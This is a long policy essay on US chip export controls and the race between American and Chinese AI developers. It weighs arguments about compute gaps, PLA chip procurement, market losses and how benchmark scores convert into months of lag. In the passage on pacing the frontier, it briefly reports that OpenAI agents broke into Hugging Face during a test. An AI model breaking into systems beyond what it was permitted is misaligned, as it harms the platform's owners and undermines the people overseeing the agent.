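Companies' actions during a shortage are better evidence than their statements, since an executive may blame chips to excuse a weak product or to lobby for looser rules. After Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released a new model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers and it limited new registrations for its coding service to 20% of their previous daily level. An article from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis cites this to argue that chip limits restrict Chinese companies' ability to serve a good model to the world, even when they can build one. But a shortage does not prove that the controls caused it. Anthropic, which can buy whatever Nvidia will sell, has also had more demand than its chips could meet.

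### The right idea, late and leaky

Many people who accept the theory strongly criticize the policy. Schneider thought the October 2022 controls were excellent and the 2023 update was late but effective. He gave no more than a C+ to the December 2024 rules, which restricted high-bandwidth memory among other things, and said that by then the controls were plainly failing to slow China's progress in advanced chipmaking.

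Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in the same discussion that the 2022 rules first caused panic among toolmakers, but that Chinese purchases surged once companies saw how many loopholes the rules contained. Allen, who also took part, blamed the rulemaking process. Several government departments, American industry and allied governments negotiated over more than 200 pages of text and produced one update a year, while Chinese buyers kept looking for loopholes and stockpiled what they expected to lose access to.

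Some gaps in the controls reopened after officials had closed them. According to Feith, the Biden administration made the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad part of its January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of chips, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing the whole rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could then apparently buy Blackwell chips until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists other gaps, including cloud access and servicing restricted tools after they are sold.

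The policy succeeded if the rules, as BIS wrote and enforced them, made Chinese models weaker than they would otherwise have been. This is a different claim from the late-and-leaky view, which requires only that better rules would have had a larger effect. Allen accepts both, describing the implementation as flawed but still a significant contribution to American leadership. Feith says the controls have worked, especially on chipmaking tools, but also gives the Senate a long list of failures.

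The claim that chip limits constrain capability can't be tested if any Chinese lag is credited to the controls and any catch-up is blamed on leaks. A better test is to compare Chinese developers' progress with the chips they actually obtained, by any route, rather than with the strictness of the rules. If developers made the same progress whether or not the chips arrived, the claim would be wrong however well the rules were enforced.

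A judgement that the controls were too weak has to consider the consequences of strengthening them, and it is also unclear whether a much tighter policy was ever available. Schneider called effective controls "relatively straightforward" to write, and wanted Washington to threaten foreign toolmakers with huge fines instead of waiting for Japan and the Netherlands to agree. But in 2025 the Trump administration shelved a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, after Beijing threatened retaliation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) that leaders must weigh AI against the rest of the US-China relationship, including rare earths.

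### A lead to spend on safety

Some supporters of the controls want a lead over China so that American developers can slow down without losing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated in November that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

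This limit is tight. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the average American lead at seven months. If American progress fell to half its speed and Chinese progress did not change, the lead would disappear after 14 months. By then, American developers would have gained seven months for safety work, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

Chip limits may constrain Chinese developers less than that, because they also learn from American models and methods. They would have less to learn from if American laboratories slowed down. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from the leaders, and concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and probably keep its lead.

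Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue for stricter controls so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down, and asked them how far ahead the country would need to be. None had a clear answer. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when to start slowing down. Qian warns that the need to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

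Amodei's figure of a year or two suggests a scale, but a usable target would also have to include what safety researchers must achieve in that time. The earlier premises are empirical, but more data on chips cannot settle how large a lead is enough, because that depends on how much risk people will accept from AI and how much from China. Controls could also widen the gap as their supporters predict without any developer slowing down.

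The largest possible lead may also be hard to reconcile with the agreement Amodei wants with Beijing. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides.

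## The case that the controls fail or backfire

Some critics of the controls think a shortage of chips barely slows China. Others accept that the shortage slows its progress, but think the United States loses more than it gains from the controls or is trying to win the wrong contest. Two of the most popular arguments undercut each other.

### Better algorithms in place of chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy relies on an outdated, "hardware-centric" view of AI. During the Cold War, computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, so restricting early semiconductors held an adversary back. AI developers can now also make progress by using more efficient algorithms, designing better models and running finished models with less computing power, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to do so. Chatham House's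 main example is DeepSeek, which it credits with building a competitive model through better memory management and artificial training data.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that under Moore's law transistors now improve by about 25% a year, while good computer science can still make algorithms ten times as efficient. He said that China has half the world's AI researchers. He also said that it has abundant electricity and empty data centres, so its companies could make up for weak chips by using more of them.

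There is some evidence that Chinese researchers changed direction. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the October 2022 controls Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little computation. They also counted "forks", the copies programmers make of an open software project to modify it. Around major US policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 a week per project, against 0.012 for American ones. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused these changes but does not establish that they did. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had another reason to turn to open models.

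These savings narrow the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones, and Amodei's point that efficient methods spread applies here too. Efficiency could still make up for fewer chips if following the leaders took much less compute than leading, or if Chinese laboratories kept their best methods secret, but many publish their models.

Chatham House's evidence also does not establish its conclusion. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not stop China from building good models, but not that they failed to slow it down. Chatham House accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes more modestly that Cold War export controls, which the United States and its allies coordinated through a committee known as CoCom, delayed adversaries from acquiring technology but did not prevent it. Two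 of Chatham House's proposals, compute thresholds for training and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, are themselves controls on compute.

Whether the controls fail depends on their goal as well as on how far algorithms can replace chips. Falling costs will eventually bring any fixed capability, such as finding serious software flaws, within China's reach. The controls therefore cannot deny China that capability permanently, but they could still help the United States reach it first.

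### Losing the Chinese market

Huang is better known for arguing that the controls hand China's market to Huawei, an argument he repeated to Congress in the first week of December 2026.

Huang told an audience in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. Beyond the lost revenue, he worries that Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the income and scale to improve. Chinese programmers then write for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, the software platform that ties developers to Nvidia. Huang says China also contributes more open models, which anyone can download and run, than any other country. If those models come to run best on Huawei's chips, a company in India or Africa that wants to use them will have a reason to buy the chips too. Huang thinks American policy made the same mistake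 with 5G telecommunications, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*.

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that opposes the controls, argues that when a country exploits others' dependence on its technology, it gives them a reason to become less dependent, so the threat weakens with use. In May 2026 the group cited an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 had cut the market value of the affected American companies by $158 billion and that of their Chinese targets by $18 billion. The American companies' revenue also fell by 8.9% on average. But these figures cover much more than AI chips, and the market-value estimates leave out Huawei, whose shares are not publicly traded.

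Nvidia has prospered without China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* put its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 at $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China brought in $2.4 billion, or 2% of the total. Nvidia would have sold more there in an open market. If China had supplied a quarter of its revenue, roughly the peak share of data-centre sales before the 2023 rule, and sales elsewhere had been the same, sales to China would have been about $38 billion. That probably overstates the loss, because memory and manufacturing capacity are scarce and many of those chips would otherwise have gone to other customers.

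Lifting the controls would not restore Nvidia's old position either, because Beijing limits imports to favour domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Patel doubted that selling chips to China would create lasting loyalty. He said Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well there, but Chinese companies still came to dominate both markets. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so developers can evidently switch. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. Both could be right, because a leading laboratory can pay engineers to move a model between chips, while a small company abroad will probably choose whatever works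 immediately.

Huawei would also need enough competitive chips to export. American Action Forum, using figures from Stanford University, reports that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Patel added that Huawei's chips, made with older manufacturing methods, would have to compete abroad with Nvidia's newest. Huang thinks manufacturing matters less. He says Blackwell's transistors are only about 75% better than Hopper's, but better design and software make Blackwell 50 times as good overall. His warning is about the next few years, so current market shares do not refute it. In the kind of shift he fears, DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026).

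The market-loss argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips hardly matter. If Chinese developers can replace Nvidia's chips with better algorithms or larger numbers of weak chips, losing access to Nvidia does China little harm, and America loses only money. But if Nvidia's chips are much better, the controls deprive China of something valuable, as Washington intended. Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang how he could say both that Nvidia would beat Huawei on quality and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang answered that buyers take what they can get when they have no better choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang tries to hold incompatible positions on many things.

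Huang's position is consistent if China already has all the compute it needs for anything dangerous, because more Nvidia chips would then change who earns the money but not what China can do. Huang told Patel that China had passed that threshold. Patel replied that no such threshold exists, because every extra chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of one, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang's own principles seem to support Patel. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That would add little to America's security if compute stopped mattering at the level China has already reached.

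Whether developers become locked in and how quickly Huawei can replace Nvidia are questions of fact. But Huang also asked why the chip industry should lose a whole market for the benefit of companies that build models. Even a perfect forecast of Huawei's output would not settle how much revenue the United States should give up to delay Chinese AI by a few months, or who should bear the loss.

### If superintelligence is far off

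Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) ties the value of the controls to a forecast of AI progress. It starts from a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence (systems that substantially surpass humans at all cognitive tasks) or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals will find it hard to copy, and the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

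Brookings agrees that the case for the controls depends on AI timelines, but concludes against them. A short lead could be decisive if the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent advantage. But if AI is becoming an ordinary commercial product, a rival some months behind will soon have much the same product, and American suppliers will meanwhile have lost the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese competitors.

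The forecast has held up poorly. In February 2026 Brookings thought that AI scaling had "hit a wall" and that language models were becoming hard to tell apart. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, whose designers put security first. AI has since begun to speed up its own development. Brookings' reasoning therefore supports strict controls more strongly now than it did in February.

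A short lead can also matter without superintelligence. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave American companies early access so that they could fix flaws in their software. Patel argued that American laboratories reached this capability first because they had more compute. If a Chinese laboratory had reached it first, it could have exploited the flaws before anyone fixed them. Huang countered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of compute that was "abundantly available in China". If he is right, something other than a shortage of chips kept Chinese developers from building it first. But the size of the final training run does not show how much compute Anthropic needed for the experiments that led to Mythos.

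The market-loss argument also depends on how quickly AI develops. Huawei would need years to build a worldwide alternative to Nvidia. If the most dangerous period in AI comes before then, the controls deliver their benefit before they do their main harm, but that harm has time to grow if AI develops slowly. Patel said that China might eventually out-manufacture everybody, but that the next few years were critical. Huang answered that, if so, it was even more important for the world's AI to be built on American technology in those years.

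This disagreement is mainly about the future, and evidence can shift it, as it has since February. But governments must choose a policy before they know how fast AI will develop. People who fear Chinese superintelligence far more than they regret lost chip sales will want strict controls even if they think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, and that preference is a value judgement.

### Spreading AI through the economy

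In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to pay less attention to the frontier, even if AI advances quickly. He concludes from past industrial revolutions that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, across their economies than by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, the United States pulled ahead partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply new manufacturing methods. Japan led parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy.

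The Internet Governance Project uses Ding's work to argue that AI is not a race with a finish line. It doubts that a lead of six or nine months in semiconductors would decide a war between the United States and China. It says that in Iran the United States had better chips, aircraft and intelligence, but could not make the government surrender or stop it from blocking the Strait of Hormuz.

China has some advantages in putting AI to use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, and that China's manufacturing strength and its open models reinforce each other. China has also been connecting its data-rich eastern provinces to computing centres in the west, where energy is plentiful. The Internet Governance Project reports that the programme's hubs and data-centre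 clusters held 80% of national computing capacity by the end of 2025. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so his theory does not by itself predict that China will win.

The weak point in using this theory against the controls is that spreading AI also takes chips. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that deployment depends less on the best processor than on scale, and that trained models can run on less advanced hardware if there is enough of it. If China cannot make plenty of ordinary chips, this is not an argument for letting it have the best ones. A country that used AI agents in every office and factory would need far more compute than its laboratories use for training. A limit on China's total compute could therefore slow the spread of AI there even if one well-supplied laboratory kept up with the frontier.

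Ding's theory is a good reason not to judge the controls solely by how many months China's best model is behind. It would be a reason to drop the controls if most valuable uses of AI ran on small models and cheap processors. That is plausible for inspecting parts on a production line, but less plausible for agents that work on a problem for hours.

Defenders of the controls can also reply that AI, unlike the electric motor, now helps to improve itself, so an early lead might grow. This dispute is largely factual, but there have been only a few industrial revolutions to learn from, and none involved a technology that helps to improve itself. The choice of target also depends on priorities, since a government concerned with long-run wealth will care more about adoption, while one that fears a sudden wave of cyberattacks will care more about the frontier.

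### What the Chinese military needs

BIS gave military reasons for the 2022 controls, and critics questioned them at once. That October, observers told the South China Morning Post that the controls would have little short-term effect on Chinese arms production because the military used older chips than civilian companies did. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, said the controls would not stop technologies on course for 2027, and thought they were probably aimed at what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would have in 2035. US intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping wants the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027.

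The PLA publishes many of its tenders, so researchers can see some of what it tries to buy. Before the controls, it wanted American chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 97 AI chips in public purchase records, nearly all of them designed by four American companies. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* reports that the study covered 21,088 contracts from April to November 2020, and that none specified an AI chip from a Chinese company.

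Chinese military and government buyers kept seeking American chips after the controls took effect. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when sales were still legal, but the H100 reached the market only as the controls took effect. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program. Some buyers asked for American chips inside Chinese-branded servers, and a logistics force rented computing time instead of buying hardware. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls made buying harder without ending the PLA's access.

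The known quantities are small by the standards of frontier AI. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, costing about $55 million. If each computer has eight AI chips, as is common, the cluster would hold about 3,800, compared with about 25,000 used to train GPT-4. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes, some with defence ties, bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

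Most of the projects are also modest. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including requests for systems to recognise faces, detect submarines and combine data from different sensors. Most of those it analysed had relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system. The requests do not show which projects succeeded, and all these studies lack data on classified purchases.

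The PLA also uses models from China's commercial laboratories. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Both are far smaller than those companies' largest models, and either would fit on one or two H100s.

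Huang has said that the PLA cannot rely on American chips for security reasons. The tenders show that parts of the PLA still want them, although many of the tenders also require domestic technology. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, published in the Taipei Times (2025), found that PLA-affiliated organisations were also seeking and using Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick say their records cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses.

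This evidence supports much of the military objection. Export controls can hardly stop the PLA from getting a few dozen chips, and many of the tasks in its tenders do not need more. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls can still hold the PLA back indirectly. China's best models come from commercial laboratories, which need many thousands of chips, and the PLA then adopts those models. Slowing the laboratories should eventually leave the PLA with weaker models.

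How much that matters depends on the task. A slightly older model can translate intercepted messages almost as well as a new one, but a better model, Mythos, found software flaws that people and earlier tools had missed for decades. The military case for the controls is therefore strongest for cyber operations and weakest for the routine surveillance and data analysis requested in many of the PLA's published tenders. Tenders alone cannot resolve this factual dispute, because they record what the PLA asked for and not how much better it would fight with a newer model.

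## The gap in computing power and the gap in model capability

Both sides of this debate base their arguments on how far China trails the United States in compute and in model capability. Researchers estimate that American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, but that their best models are only about seven months ahead. A compute gap that large should produce a lead of about a year. Either something else is helping Chinese developers or one of the estimates is wrong.

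### How much less compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers only large AI systems and reports that about 75% of their total performance is in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on such systems in China as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

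These totals show where the chips are, but Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the chips they can use. One writer added up the chips from every source, legal and illegal, and another worked backwards from the compute that China's models would need for training and for serving users. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the true figure is within an order of magnitude of this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100e, based on the power capacity of its data centres.

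The Institute for Progress estimates a higher supply for China, 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That would be 1.9-fold growth in a year. Epoch AI finds that the compute in chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued, China's share would shrink.

The gap between leading laboratories is wider than the gap between the countries, possibly because China spreads a smaller stock of chips across many companies. The sixteenfold figure also comes from the Institute for Progress, and ChinaTalk notes that it already includes the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

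The gap in spending is similar. OpenAI spent about 14 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai and MiniMax did together in the periods Epoch AI compared. Epoch AI had to use accounts for the two Chinese companies that run into 2025, when compute budgets were larger, so the gap in any single year was probably wider. But Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups, and the gap with Alibaba or ByteDance would be smaller.

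Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what China can build with its own chips. It has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and so how much power the site could use, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

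Xataka concludes that China's bottleneck is chips, whereas Western companies are short of electricity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power, so a Chinese site would have 40% of the compute of an American site with the same electricity supply. Horinger does not show how much compute the best-supplied Chinese laboratory has, because that laboratory may depend on Nvidia chips in China or abroad.

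### How test scores become months

A capability lag in months starts with a scale on which every model has one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, builds its scale with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method, item response theory, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

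p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, using a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

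To find when American models passed the best Chinese model's score, Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears.

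Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score of 148.6 would have put it more than eight months behind GPT-5, which had passed that level in August 2025. The average lag over several years is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models.

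These figures use public release dates, so they probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It would therefore add about two months to the lead.

### Why the measures disagree

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests.

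| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

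V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on well-known science and mathematics tests, where scores are close to the maximum and no longer separate good models from better ones. It falls far behind on the first three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. PortBench is private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, so developers could hardly have trained on either. CAISI reported a similar pattern in November 2025 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark against GPT-5's 73.5%.

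Critics have challenged CAISI's finding. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the same department that writes the export controls. The Decoder also notes that CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap.

The weighting is also open to question. CAISI gives each of five subjects a fifth of the total weight, regardless of its number of tests. Three mathematics tests share one fifth, while the hacking test and the abstract puzzles get a fifth each, so two of V4 Pro's weakest results account for 40% of the total. Other reasonable weights would give a different lag, and a single ability scale cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample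 of the tasks, and outsiders cannot rerun the private tests.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which counts in its favour. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that the model was running properly. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch AI's long-run average. The claim that the gap is widening needs more care, because the difference in scores can grow while the lag in months stays the same. This happens whenever the frontier speeds up, since seven months of progress then brings a larger gain in scores.

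Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites the Index's finding that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The lead was 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks.

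*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the two models' Arena ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. A percentage describes this lead poorly because only the difference between ratings has a meaning. The lead is 2.7% of the lower rating, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes.

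Other percentages have the same problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Converting any of these figures into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same scale rise.

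Voters also judge a different skill, because most people can tell which of two answers reads better, but few can tell which model would do better at 20 hours of difficult work. In July 2026, Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But that same month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found it well behind the best American models at hacking.

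The two institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets a hacker run any code on the target's computer. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

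UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. UK AISI does not expect these lags to predict whether Chinese models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer model but gives no lag in months, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on the V8 benchmark alone.

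The latest standings favour the United States more clearly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the widening comes from the new tests. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and expects the lag to reach as much as nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months. Measures that compare models on many difficult tasks therefore mostly put the lag between four and nine months.

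### Converting months into compute

A growth rate can be used to convert a lag in months into a gap in computing power, and vice versa. Suppose that effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing, grows g-fold a year at the frontier. The frontier then has g^(L/12) times as much effective compute as a developer who is L months behind. If growth is tenfold a year, a seven-month lag equals a gap of 10^(7/12), or about fourfold. By the same calculation, a tenfold shortage of compute should put a developer 12 months behind.

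The growth rate is uncertain. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI figures showing that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but this excludes gains from better methods. Combining McGuire's figure for training compute with Amodei's guess about efficiency gave about 17-fold a year. The Institute for Progress's estimate of a 13-month lead implies about 13-fold a year.

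| Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute gap equal to a 7-month lag | Lag from a tenfold shortage | Lag from a sixteenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (training compute only) | 2.6-fold | 17 months | 21 months |
| 10-fold (round number) | 3.8-fold | 12 months | 14 months |
| 13-fold (Institute for Progress) | 4.5-fold | 11 months | 13 months |
| 17-fold (McGuire and Amodei) | 5.2-fold | 10 months | 12 months |

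At every growth rate in the table, a sixteenfold shortage of compute would put Chinese laboratories well over seven months behind. At 13-fold growth, they perform as if they had about 3.6 times as much compute as they do.

Data on individual models give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that the run for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored slightly lower, 148.2 against 150, with about an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency grows 13-fold a year, the later release would explain only about a threefold saving. But final runs use a minority of development compute, and Moonshot may have skipped experiments that OpenAI had to run.

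Chinese developers could be making up the difference by training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, and by using methods that others have already tested. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Knowing that something is possible also helps, even without a model's outputs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it.

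But the difference could also be partly measurement error. The calculation assumes that both countries' laboratories use the same share of their compute to improve their models. If American laboratories use a larger share to serve customers, the sixteenfold figure overstates their advantage in development. With the national ratio of seven to one and 13-fold growth, the predicted lag is only about nine months. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased American models raises the observed lag to nine months as well, which matches the prediction. The laboratory ratio is more relevant because laboratories build the models, but nobody knows it precisely enough to say how much help Chinese developers get from other sources.

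### Whether the chip shortage causes the lag

Even if the two gaps matched perfectly, that would not show that American export controls caused either. The best test would compare the lag before and after the controls began, but Epoch AI's scores start in January 2023, three months after the first chip limits took effect.

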